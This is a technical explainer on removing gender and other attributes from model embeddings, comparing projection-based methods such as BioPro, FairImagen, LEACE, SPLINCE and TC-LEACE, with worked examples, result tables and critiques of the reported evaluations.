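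A perfect selector would project every neutral image and no explicit one. On LLaVA-1.5, its neutral score would be 20.3 percent, the same as when every image is projected, and its explicit score would stay at 80.3. Its composite score would be 20.3, compared with 27.4 for projecting everything and 25.7 for BioPro. BioPro's threshold therefore achieves about a quarter of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over projecting everything. On LLaVA-NeXT, where a perfect selector's composite score would be 11.3, the threshold achieves about 60 percent of that improvement.

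Even with perfect selection, a fifth of LLaVA-1.5's captions for neutral images would still mention gender. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear edit may not fully separate gender from other content when a model has entangled them. The language model that writes the caption can also still use the skateboard as a cue for "man" after the projection has removed the gender directions.

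## What changes when the output must show a gender?

A captioning system that no longer has a gender cue can write "a person", but an image generator usually has to show a nurse as a woman or a man, even when the prompt leaves gender open. If projection removes gender from the prompt's embedding, the generator uses its default.

### The generator's default

Suppose a generator draws a woman whenever s + b + r is above zero, where s is the gender component of the prompt's embedding (positive for female), b is the generator's lean for that occupation, and r is a standard normal random number from the noise that starts each picture. For "a nurse", let s = 0.3 and b = 1.5. The generator then draws a woman 96 percent of the time. Projection sets s to zero, which lowers this only to 93 percent because the generator's lean remains. Drawing women and men equally often requires s = −1.5, so the edit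 has to move the embedding past zero to the male side.

Real image generators can lean masculine when the prompt gives no gender. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) compared pictures from captions that differed only in the words "person", "woman" and "man". In three early versions of Stable Diffusion, the "person" pictures resembled the "man" pictures more than the "woman" pictures. In version 1.4, the text embeddings of the neutral prompts were also closer to the masculine ones (average cosine 0.931) than to the feminine ones (0.909). In version 2.0, the two cosines were almost equal, at 0.982 and 0.980, but the pictures leaned masculine at least as much as before. This suggests that part of the default arises after the embedding, in the network that draws the picture, so projecting the embeddings can't remove it. The measures compare whole pictures, including objects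 and layout, so they aren't direct counts of men and women.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar offset in Stable Diffusion 3. The method first projects the prompt's embedding onto directions that preserve its content but not the differences between group averages. It then adds back a random amount of one group's direction, drawn from the amounts found in real gendered prompts. When the researchers varied this amount for "firefighter", negative values gave mostly men and large positive values mostly women, but the proportion of women began to rise clearly only above zero. The researchers attribute this to the male-dominated prompts used for fitting, though a default towards men in the generator would produce the same pattern.

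The random component also makes the people look more natural. Fu and colleagues found that faces generated without it were "overly neutral". For example, removing it produced a clean-shaven firefighter where the full method produced a bearded one.

Papers on image generators measure gender balance on different scales. For two genders, most of these scales convert exactly to the majority share, which is the average share of pictures showing the more common gender. A majority share of 50 percent is parity. FairImagen, which combines projection with gendered noise, reached 77 percent in a small development test. The share was 93 percent without the projection and 92 percent when noise in arbitrary directions replaced the gendered noise, so the method needs both parts.

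### Calibrating the projection

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* had already modified the projector in 2023, for a different reason. A few prompts such as "a photo of a man" give a noisy estimate of the gender directions. The paper therefore starts from the orthogonal projector P₀ built from those prompts, and adds a set S of counterfactual pairs whose embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ should match after the edit, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". It chooses the matrix P that minimises

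‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the projector, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. Setting the derivative to zero gives

P = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The second factor shrinks an embedding more along directions where the pairs differ more. If u is a singular direction of the difference vectors, with singular value σ, the factor multiplies the embedding's component along u by 1/(1 + λσ²/|S|). For example, 10 percent of the component remains when λσ²/|S| is 9, and about 91 percent remains when it is 0.1. The method therefore doesn't require choosing how many directions to delete.

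Chuang and colleagues tested this on CLIP with Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The background is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer without causing it. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier is least accurate on. On the smaller of two CLIP models, plain projection raised it from 39.6 to 48.1 percent, and calibration raised it to 74.0 percent. When the same model classified celebrities' hair colour, where gender was the shortcut, plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9 to 61.4 percent, while calibration raised it to 82.2 percent.

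The pairs had to name the class, because worst-group accuracy fell to 57.5 percent for birds and 52.8 percent for hair colour when they described only the background or the gender.

For image generation, they dropped P₀ and kept only the shrinking factor, to balance gender rather than erase it. They fitted the matrix on 80 occupations and tested it on 20 others with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the unseen occupations, the majority gender's share fell from 79 to 75 percent according to their automatic classifier, and from 83 to 76 percent according to human annotators. Neither the original nor the edited model generated images of women as carpenters or builders, and pictures of mathematicians barely became more racially diverse.

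These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the edit still moves the gender component towards zero, which leaves a strong default gender in place.

### Is it enough to correct the text?

Chuang and colleagues edited only text embeddings, but image embeddings also carry gender. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* retested their two methods on a large CLIP model and compared them with its own method, which edits both kinds of embedding. The accuracy gap in the table is the average difference between two groups in how often the model recognises a hair colour correctly, taken across four groups defined by gender and age and reported for the hair colour with the larger average. F1 combines precision and recall. Search skew again compares the mix of groups in the results with that in the collection, and search recall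 is how often the right image appears in the top five. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Edit | Accuracy gap, hair colour | F1, hair colour | Search skew, COCO | Search recall, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 54.0 | 13.4 | 83.8 |
| Projection, text only | 42.1 | 49.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Calibrated projection, text only | 42.4 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 75.2 |
| The paper's method, text and images | 40.1 | 56.5 | 10.1 | 81.1 |

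The paper concludes that a debiasing method should correct both text and image embeddings, but its ablation suggests that this accounts for only part of the difference. On another photograph collection, Flickr30K, its method reduced search skew from 20.3 to 13.3 by editing only text, to 13.4 by editing only images, and to 11.8 by editing both. Either edit alone achieved about four fifths of the full reduction.

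With a full orthogonal projection, the second edit would add even less. If q is a query and m a photograph, then

(Pq)·(Pm) = q·(PPm) = q·(Pm) = (Pq)·m

so projecting the photograph as well can change only its length, which matters if the system rescales it afterwards. The paper's method removes gender only partly. When an embedding's gender component is small, its formula keeps about 38 percent of that component. Editing one side therefore leaves about 38 percent of the gender term in the dot product, and editing both leaves about 15 percent (0.38² ≈ 0.15).

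The choice of subspace probably explains more of the gap. According to the paper, the older methods project out whole prompt embeddings, including what the prompts have in common, while the newer one uses only the differences between prompts. All of these methods take their directions from text, which may miss some of the ways gender varies across photographs.

An image generator receives only the text embedding, so for generation the remaining problem is the default.

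### Pushing a prompt towards the other gender

BioPro, which spares explicit photographs in captioning by means of a threshold, handles generation differently. For an occupation that the generator usually draws as a woman, Lin and colleagues look for a matrix that also moves embeddings towards the male side. Let the columns of Z_f and Z_m be the embeddings of matching female and male prompts, and let P⊥ be the orthogonal projector. They minimise

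‖P − P⊥‖² + λ‖PZ_f − Z_m‖²

The first term keeps P close to the projector. The second asks P to turn each female prompt into its male counterpart, whereas Chuang and colleagues asked only that the two end up in the same place. Half the derivative with respect to P is

(P − P⊥) + λ(PZ_f − Z_m)Z_fᵀ

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms that contain P gives P(I + λZ_fZ_fᵀ) = P⊥ + λZ_mZ_fᵀ, and so

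P = (P⊥ + λZ_mZ_fᵀ)(I + λZ_fZ_fᵀ)⁻¹

Swapping Z_f and Z_m gives a second matrix, for occupations that the generator usually draws as men.

To see what this does, take embeddings with two numbers, the first for gender (positive for female) and the second for "nurse". Let "a female nurse" be (1, 1), "a male nurse" (−1, 1) and "a nurse" (0.5, 1). Orthogonal projection sends all three to (0, 1). With λ = 1 and this one pair, the formula gives

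P = [−1/3 −1/3; 0 1]

which sends "a nurse" to (−0.5, 1), on the male side of zero. This is the kind of push that the generator's default calls for.

P is no longer a projection. Applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying P again moves (−0.5, 1) to about (−0.17, 1). P also shortens and reverses the gender direction instead of deleting it, turning (1, 0) into (−1/3, 0). The guarantees about projection therefore no longer apply, and the outcome depends on λ.

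The same matrix sends "a female nurse" to (−0.67, 1), further to the male side than "a nurse", because the second term produces this shift. At a high enough strength, a request for a female nurse should produce a man.

Both terms are necessary. When Lin and colleagues left out the first, the generator produced pure noise. The second term does not constrain what P does to embeddings perpendicular to all the female prompts, and the smallest matrix that satisfies it maps them to zero, which probably destroys most of the prompt. The first term makes P act on those embeddings as the ordinary projector does.

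Prompts outside the fitting set may also move. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, study similar least-squares edits that remove objects or artistic styles from image generators. They prove that such an edit can disturb a concept it should preserve if that concept is correlated with the one being changed. They therefore allow only edits that leave a list of concepts exactly unchanged. To put "a female nurse" on such a list, BioPro would have to fit the push on neutral prompts instead, because its second term uses "a female nurse" as an example of what to move.

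### The test on FLUX

Lin and colleagues tested BioPro on FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell, two image generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, five stereotyped as male and five as female. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the gender in each picture. The table gives the skew, which is the share of pictures showing the more common gender. "Projection alone" is BioPro without the second term, and the fairness instruction is a sentence in the prompt such as "Please avoid gender bias."

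| Edit | FLUX.1-dev, male-stereotyped | FLUX.1-dev, female-stereotyped | FLUX.1-dev, all | FLUX.1-schnell, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| Projection alone | 87.8 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Projection from Chuang and colleagues | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | 98.7 |
| SFID | 93.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 99.0 |
| BendVLM | 80.8 | 96.4 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Fairness instruction | 75.4 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
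| FairImagen | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 64.6 |
| BioPro | 60.8 | 74.8 | 67.8 | 60.4 |

Projection alone achieved almost nothing, as expected from the argument about defaults. The two methods that did much better, FairImagen and BioPro, both put gender back into the embedding after removing it. BioPro came closest to parity, but about three quarters of its FLUX.1-dev pictures for female-stereotyped jobs still showed whichever gender appeared more often for that job. With 100 pictures per job, a perfectly fair generator would average about 54% on this measure. Chance could move each average by one or two points, so BioPro's 4.7-point lead over FairImagen on FLUX.1-dev is probably real but not large.

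The fairness instruction reduced the majority share for male-stereotyped jobs, but raised it for female-stereotyped ones. It seems to have added women everywhere.

With BioPro, each model drew the wrong gender for only 0.2 percent of the explicit prompts, and scores for image quality and for how well the picture matched the prompt hardly changed. Because errors were rare, Lin and colleagues apply the matrix to every prompt, without the selection step they use for captions.

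That result is hard to reconcile with the toy example and with a test on an older generator. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* applied the two methods of Chuang and colleagues to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Human annotators checked 500 pictures for the five explicit prompts whose pictures matched their text worst. The original model drew the requested gender 75.4 percent of the time. This fell to 53.4 percent after plain projection, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and to 56.6 percent after the calibrated version. The paper's own partial edit kept it at 74.6 percent. All three edits lowered the majority share for neutral prompts from 84 percent to 78 or 79, so the two projection methods did more damage to explicit prompts without balancing neutral ones any better than the partial edit did.

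The difference may come partly from the choice of the five worst prompts and partly from how the generators receive text. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has one text encoder, so editing its output changes everything the generator gets from the prompt. FLUX has two, a CLIP encoder and a larger T5 encoder, and Lin and colleagues applied the competing methods only to the output of the CLIP encoder. The word "woman" could still reach the generator through T5. This would explain why those methods made almost no errors on explicit prompts, and perhaps why most of them had so little effect on neutral ones. FairImagen normally edits the embeddings of individual words as well as the summary of the whole prompt, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

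### A separate strength for each profession

Lin and colleagues set the calibration strength λ separately for each test profession, at values from 0.1 to 100. This is a serious weakness because the score of 67.8 therefore measures what BioPro can achieve after tuning for a known job. Someone who types a new prompt has no tuned λ. They must also know which gender the generator is biased toward in order to choose between the two matrices.

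Some tuning of this kind may be unavoidable, because balance in the toy generator requires s = −b and every occupation has its own b. Estimating b by generating a batch of pictures for each new prompt and counting the men and women would take far more computation than multiplying by a matrix. Chuang and colleagues used one strength for all occupations and got a smaller improvement. Testing BioPro with one fixed strength would show how much of its advantage comes from the tuning.

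The choice of test professions is also flawed. Lin and colleagues describe the fitting and test professions as strictly disjoint, but four of the ten test professions (farmer, driver, banker and police) appear in both lists. All four are stereotypically male.

The overlap probably matters less than the tuning. If the overlap had produced BioPro's lead over FairImagen, the lead should be larger for male-stereotyped jobs than for female-stereotyped ones. It was larger on FLUX.1-dev (7.2 points against 2.2), but smaller on FLUX.1-schnell (1.4 against 7.0). Chuang and colleagues' matrix also carried over well to new occupations, reducing the average distance between male and female prompts from 0.54 to 0.16, compared with 0.56 to 0.14 for the occupations used in fitting.

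### Brightness

The same method can also shift a continuous attribute such as brightness. Lin and colleagues observed that prompts such as "a photo of the sky" mostly produce bright scenes. They fitted a matrix on pairs of light and dark prompts, then generated 100 pictures each of sky, forest, grassland and sea. Average luminance fell from 51.2 to 42.4 on FLUX.1-dev and from 52.7 to 31.4 on FLUX.1-schnell, and a larger λ produced more night skies. The pictures matched their prompts as well as before or slightly better, but image quality scores fell by 1.4 points on FLUX.1-dev and 3.6 on FLUX.1-schnell.

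This shows control over brightness, but not the greater diversity that Lin and colleagues claim. Average luminance can fall because the generator now draws a mixture of day and night, or because it makes every picture somewhat darker. They would need to report the spread of luminance to distinguish the two. Brightness also has no obvious equivalent of parity, so someone has to decide how dark an unbiased set of skies should be. The lists overlap here too, since "sea" was among the scenes used for fitting.

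### Writing the gender into the prompt

A much simpler method is to ask for a man in half the prompts and a woman in the other half. Fu and colleagues included this in their main test of 100 occupations on Stable Diffusion 3. It reduced the majority share from 92 to 63 percent, while FairImagen reduced it to 72 percent. The simpler method also produced better images than FairImagen, and the two matched the prompts about equally well. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because people have to write the prompts by hand for each image, but for a list of occupations a short script could insert the gender words.

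Prompting did much worse for age. On a scale where 1 means that young, middle-aged and elderly people appear equally often, prompting raised the score only from 0.165 to 0.210, while FairImagen reached 0.412.

Inserting genders also adds women where the prompt implies a man. Fu and colleagues tried "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", citing 2024 press reports about historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini. With inserted genders, some of the blacksmiths were women, while FairImagen still drew mostly men. Fu and colleagues count FairImagen's result as preserving the prompt's meaning, but FairImagen has no information about history. Its edit was most likely too weak to overcome a strong default toward men. A strong stereotype about a modern occupation would survive the edit in the same way.

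## What task information is lost when attribute and task are correlated?

A projection fitted only to gender can remove information that the embeddings' task needs. Suppose a classifier sorts biographies by profession, and most surgeons in its data are men while most nurses are women. The directions that separate surgeons from nurses then overlap with the directions that separate men from women, so projecting out gender also removes part of the difference between the professions.

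### Projecting along a slant

In a two-dimensional example, gender varies along a = (1, 0) and profession along t = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Projecting out a sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns t into (0, 0.8). The squared length of t falls from 1 to 0.64, and this 36 percent loss equals the square of the cosine.

An oblique projection can delete a and keep all of t. For any vector b that isn't perpendicular to a, the matrix

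P = I − abᵀ / (b·a)

sends a to zero and leaves every vector perpendicular to b unchanged. Choosing b = a gives the orthogonal projection. To protect t, choose b perpendicular to t, for example (0.8, −0.6). This gives

P = [0 0.75; 0 1]

which sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to itself. Both projections move each point parallel to the gender axis. The orthogonal one stops at the vertical axis, and the oblique one stops at the line through t.

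The oblique projection can lengthen vectors. It sends (0, 1), which has no gender component, to (0.75, 1), which is 25 percent longer. The stretching gets worse as the two directions get closer. At a cosine of 0.95, the projection makes some vectors 3.2 times as long, and if the directions coincide, no projection can delete one and keep the other.

An alternative is to estimate the task and attribute subspaces together and require them to be orthogonal, as Holstege et al. do in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Deleting one subspace then leaves the other intact. But if the true directions are 53 degrees apart, as in the example, two orthogonal subspaces can't match both, and some of the attribute remains.

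### LEACE: the smallest edit that equalises the averages

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the 2023 method mentioned earlier, chooses its slant for a different reason. It changes the embeddings as little as possible.

Let x be an embedding and z its attribute label, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and assume that the embeddings average zero. Write Σ_xz for the vector of covariances between z and each coordinate of x. With two groups, this vector is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group averages, where p is the share of men. LEACE finds the matrix P that minimises

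average of ‖Px − x‖², subject to PΣ_xz = 0

The constraint makes the group averages equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness. Many projections satisfy it, and LEACE picks the one that moves the embeddings least. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings by multiplying them by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. The cloud of points becomes round, with variance 1 in every direction.
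2. Delete the direction of WΣ_xz by ordinary orthogonal projection. If q is that direction scaled to length 1, the projector is I − qqᵀ.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹.

Together these give

P = W⁻¹(I − qqᵀ)W

LEACE's projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually oblique in the original one. If the mean embedding isn't zero, LEACE subtracts it first and adds it back at the end.

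For example, let two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 4, and let the average man and the average woman differ by (1, 1). Whitening halves the second coordinate, so q points along (1, 0.5), and the formula gives

P = [0.2 −0.2; −0.8 0.8]

This sends (1, 1) to zero, as required. It moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the orthogonal projection that deletes (1, 1). LEACE moves them less because it relies mostly on the first coordinate to estimate how much to subtract from each embedding. In that coordinate, a gender difference of 1 stands out more clearly from the other variation.

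LEACE's objective does not depend on the task. A small movement along the profession direction increases the objective only slightly, even if that movement removes most of the information a profession classifier uses.

### SPLINCE: adding the task as a constraint

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's objective and add a second constraint. If y is the task label, such as whether a biography describes a professor, and Σ_xy is its covariance with the embedding, they require

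PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first constraint removes the attribute, and the second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. Holstege and colleagues call the method SPLINCE, though the first version of the paper called it SPLICE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the length of the task covariance is generally a weaker requirement. The vector could keep its length but change to a direction that an existing classifier wouldn't detect.

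The solution is again an oblique projection between a whitening step and its reverse:

P = W⁻¹V(KᵀV)⁻¹KᵀW

The columns of K are orthonormal and span all directions perpendicular to the whitened attribute covariance. The columns of V span the whitened task covariance and all directions perpendicular to both covariances. If the two whitened covariances are perpendicular, V and K span the same space and SPLINCE is identical to LEACE. If they are parallel, no solution exists.

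In the example with a = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the embeddings are already white. LEACE is then the orthogonal projection, and SPLINCE is the oblique projection that keeps t. SPLINCE moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 1.56, compared with 1 for LEACE.

### Retraining makes the slant irrelevant

In the same example, the orthogonal projection turns an embedding (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), and the oblique one turns it into (0.75x₂, x₂). Both results depend only on x₂, so the oblique projection preserves no more information about profession than the orthogonal one.

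Holstege and colleagues prove this more generally for any two projections that delete the same directions but have different slants. If a linear classifier is trained on the output of each without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and the loss has a single best solution, the two classifiers make identical predictions. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of projected embeddings into the other, so the classifier's weights can compensate for the difference. The amount of linear task information a projection destroys therefore depends only on the directions it deletes.

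This limits SPLINCE to two situations. One is a frozen model, where the later layers keep the weights they had before the edit, as is usual with large language models. The other is retraining with regularisation, which penalises the large weights a classifier needs to use a shrunken signal.

### Professors and gender

Holstege and colleagues tested retraining on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled by gender and profession. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors, removed gender from its last layer, and retrained the classifier with regularisation. They varied the correlation between the two labels in the training data from zero to a level where 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women were professors. The labels were uncorrelated in the test data, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly.

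As the correlation rose, SPLINCE achieved higher accuracy and worst-group accuracy than both LEACE and SAL, which in this case is the orthogonal projection. At the strongest correlation, LEACE left only 7 percent of the squared length of the task covariance, and SAL left 0.1 percent. To get the same signal, a classifier would need weights about four times as large after LEACE and about 32 times as large after SAL, and regularisation discourages large weights. With almost no regularisation, the differences between the methods disappeared, as the theorem predicts. SPLINCE also did better under strong correlation in a test on toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the attribute.

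The 0.1 percent figure means the gender and profession directions were only about two degrees apart. To keep the profession direction whole, SPLINCE had to stretch the small part of it perpendicular to gender about 32 times, along with anything else stored there. It still helped in this test, but such a large stretch could easily amplify noise in other tests.

The correlation in this experiment was artificial. The next table shows the results for the full dataset, which has 28 professions and its natural mixture of men and women. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicts a person's profession. All values are percentages or percentage points.

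| Method | Accuracy, frozen | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 14.2 | 81.6 | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4 | 13.3 | 81.5 | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1 | 12.1 | 81.6 | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1 | 12.4 | 81.6 | 13.3 |

Here SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE, even with frozen weights. Both avoid the three points of accuracy that SAL loses, so the slant of the projection matters. But LEACE, which chooses the slant that moves the embeddings least, does as well as SPLINCE, which chooses one that protects the task. Retraining removes the remaining difference. There seems to be little reason to prefer SPLINCE for ordinary data with many classes, and removing gender narrows the gap by only one or two points anyway.

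### Stereotype and fact in Llama

"Waitress" refers to a woman by definition, while "nurse" is associated with women only by stereotype. Removing bias from a language model should stop it from defaulting to "she" for a nurse but not for a waitress. To test this, Holstege and colleagues used 320 professions, each scored separately for how male it is by stereotype and how male it is in fact. They gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

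They fitted each projection on 219 professions to remove the stereotype score and applied it to the last layer without retraining. SPLINCE was also fitted to preserve the factual score. On the other 101 professions, they estimated how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model and score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
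|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, fact | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods remove most of the stereotype effect. SPLINCE has the largest factual effect in every model, and its lead over LEACE is statistically significant. But in both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raises the factual effect well above its original value. LEACE ends up closer to the original and so preserves the effect better. SPLINCE preserves it better only in Llama 3.1. Every stereotype value is slightly below 1, so the edited models lean a little against the stereotype.

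The same exaggeration appeared when Holstege and colleagues applied the projections to the raw pixels of celebrity photographs, removing information about whether a person smiles while preserving information about whether they wear glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

A third test used WinoBias, whose sentences each contain two professions and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." The model must name the profession that the pronoun refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods for two of the three Llama models, mainly on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

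### Where SPLINCE fails

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a model. On WinoBias, accuracy fell as they applied it to more layers of Llama 2 7B. They suggest this may be because the method must preserve a separate covariance for each of 40 professions, which leaves less freedom to keep the edit small. In BERT, SPLINCE had an advantage only when they edited the later layers. The covariances with gender and profession were much smaller in the earlier layers, so the projections had less to remove or preserve.

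Applying SPLINCE to several layers also made the factual effect in Llama 2 7B erratic. The effect was 15.7 originally, 37.9 after editing the last three layers, 15.1 after the last five, and 78.2 after the last nine. Holstege and colleagues read these results as evidence that the model still relies on factual information, but the fivefold increase after editing nine layers is a substantial change in behaviour.

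They also say they have no theory of when preserving the task covariance should beat LEACE. The second constraint takes priority over keeping the edit small, and the directions a middle layer uses may not be the ones that covary with the task label.

### Removing gender overall or within each profession

SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, the difference between the average embedding for men and the average embedding for women. When attribute and task are correlated, part of that difference is task information. He et al. argue that this is the wrong direction to delete.

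In the earlier example, 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women are doctors, and the rest are nurses. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each embedding has two coordinates, profession (1 for doctors, 0 for nurses) and gender (1 for men, 0 for women). The average man is at (0.8, 1) and the average woman at (0.2, 0), so they differ by (0.6, 1). Any projection that removes this direction leaves a single number, profession − 0.6 × gender, up to scale.

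| Person | Original embedding | After deleting the overall difference | After deleting the difference within professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Female doctor | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Female nurse | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After the overall deletion, men and women both average 0.2, so a linear probe given only this number can predict gender no better than a constant. But someone who knows that a person is a doctor can still tell from the number whether that person is a man or a woman. The deletion also removed task information. Male doctors and female nurses, who make up most of the data, used to be 1 apart along the profession coordinate and are now 0.4 apart.

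Deleting the gender difference within professions, (0, 1), leaves only the profession. The embedding then contains no information about gender beyond what can be inferred from the profession. A probe can still use the correlation between profession and gender to predict gender, so this edit doesn't achieve linear guardedness.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Let β be the difference between the two groups in how common the task label is, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose that the attribute makes no difference to the average embedding within either task class, and write m₁ and m₀ for the averages of the two classes. If a share π₁ of men and π₀ of women are doctors, the group averages are

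men: π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀

women: π₀m₁ + (1 − π₀)m₀

and their difference is

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀) = β(m₁ − m₀)

Removing gender overall requires this to be zero. Either β is zero, meaning that profession and gender are uncorrelated, or m₁ = m₀, meaning that the embeddings have lost their linear profession signal. If neither holds, a projection can remove gender overall or within each class, but not both.

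SPLINCE keeps the task signal by design, so it must leave some of the attribute within at least one class. More powerful erasers have the same limitation. He et al. show that an embedding that is fully independent of an attribute correlated with the task, but still contains task information, must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the task label. This applies to nonlinear methods such as Obliviator when they remove the attribute completely.

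The doctor and nurse example may also explain the odd Llama results. After the overall deletion, a male doctor has a lower number than a female one, so the gender difference within each profession has reversed. If stereotype and fact were positively correlated in the training professions, the same reversal would push the stereotype odds below 1, and all nine values are below 1. SPLINCE must also preserve the average difference between doctors and nurses, including the part that came from gender. In the example, it does this by widening the gap between doctors and nurses of the same gender from 1 to 1.56 along the profession coordinate. A similar effect would inflate the factual odds.

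### An eraser for each task class

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. It computes the covariance between embedding and attribute separately within each task class, and calls the results c₀ and c₁. It then whitens the embeddings as LEACE does, deletes the directions of both whitened covariances, and undoes the whitening:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P_C Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding, and P_C is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. With two task classes and two attribute groups, the method removes at most two directions, whereas LEACE removes one. On the data used to fit the method, no linear predictor can recover the attribute within either class. The method can still remove some task information, because the within-class differences may overlap with the task direction after whitening.

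Fitting the matrix requires examples labeled for both task and attribute, with enough examples of each of the four label combinations. The same matrix then applies to every new embedding, even if its labels are unknown.

Counterfactual pairs such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" also hold the profession fixed, so a subspace found from good pairs may damage a correlated task less than one found from labelled group averages. For the same reason, it leaves gender more predictable overall.

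### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The main test of TC-LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In the scenario He and colleagues imagined, a hospital shares X-ray embeddings so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two are strongly correlated. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung, and β is about 0.77.

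The table gives results for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. Each value is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Within diagnoses" means that the classifier is given the diagnosis and the test compares only images that share it. The tube classifiers can be linear or nonlinear unless the row is labeled "linear".

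| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176, while TC-LEACE reduced it by only 0.042. After LEACE, the linear classifier detected treated collapsed lungs less well than untreated ones, although it had detected them better before. The overall deletion caused the same problem when it moved the male doctors towards the female nurses.

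The two methods hid the tube about equally well within each diagnosis, so TC-LEACE's benefit here was a more useful embedding, not better privacy. A small neural network could still detect collapsed lungs almost as well as before with either method, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder for a linear classifier to detect.

After LEACE, the embedding still predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A standard privacy check would have missed most of this leakage because it compares AUROCs across all patients. On that comparison, the embedding alone scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so it would seem to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE would do worse than LEACE on the same check because it is designed to keep the link between tube and diagnosis.

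He and colleagues also fitted both methods directly on the embeddings to be released, to separate the unavoidable leakage from ordinary estimation error. After LEACE, a linear classifier that knew the diagnosis could still predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. After TC-LEACE, the values were 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance. The leakage predicted by the proof therefore does occur, but it is small for linear classifiers. Most of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear information, which neither method is designed to remove.

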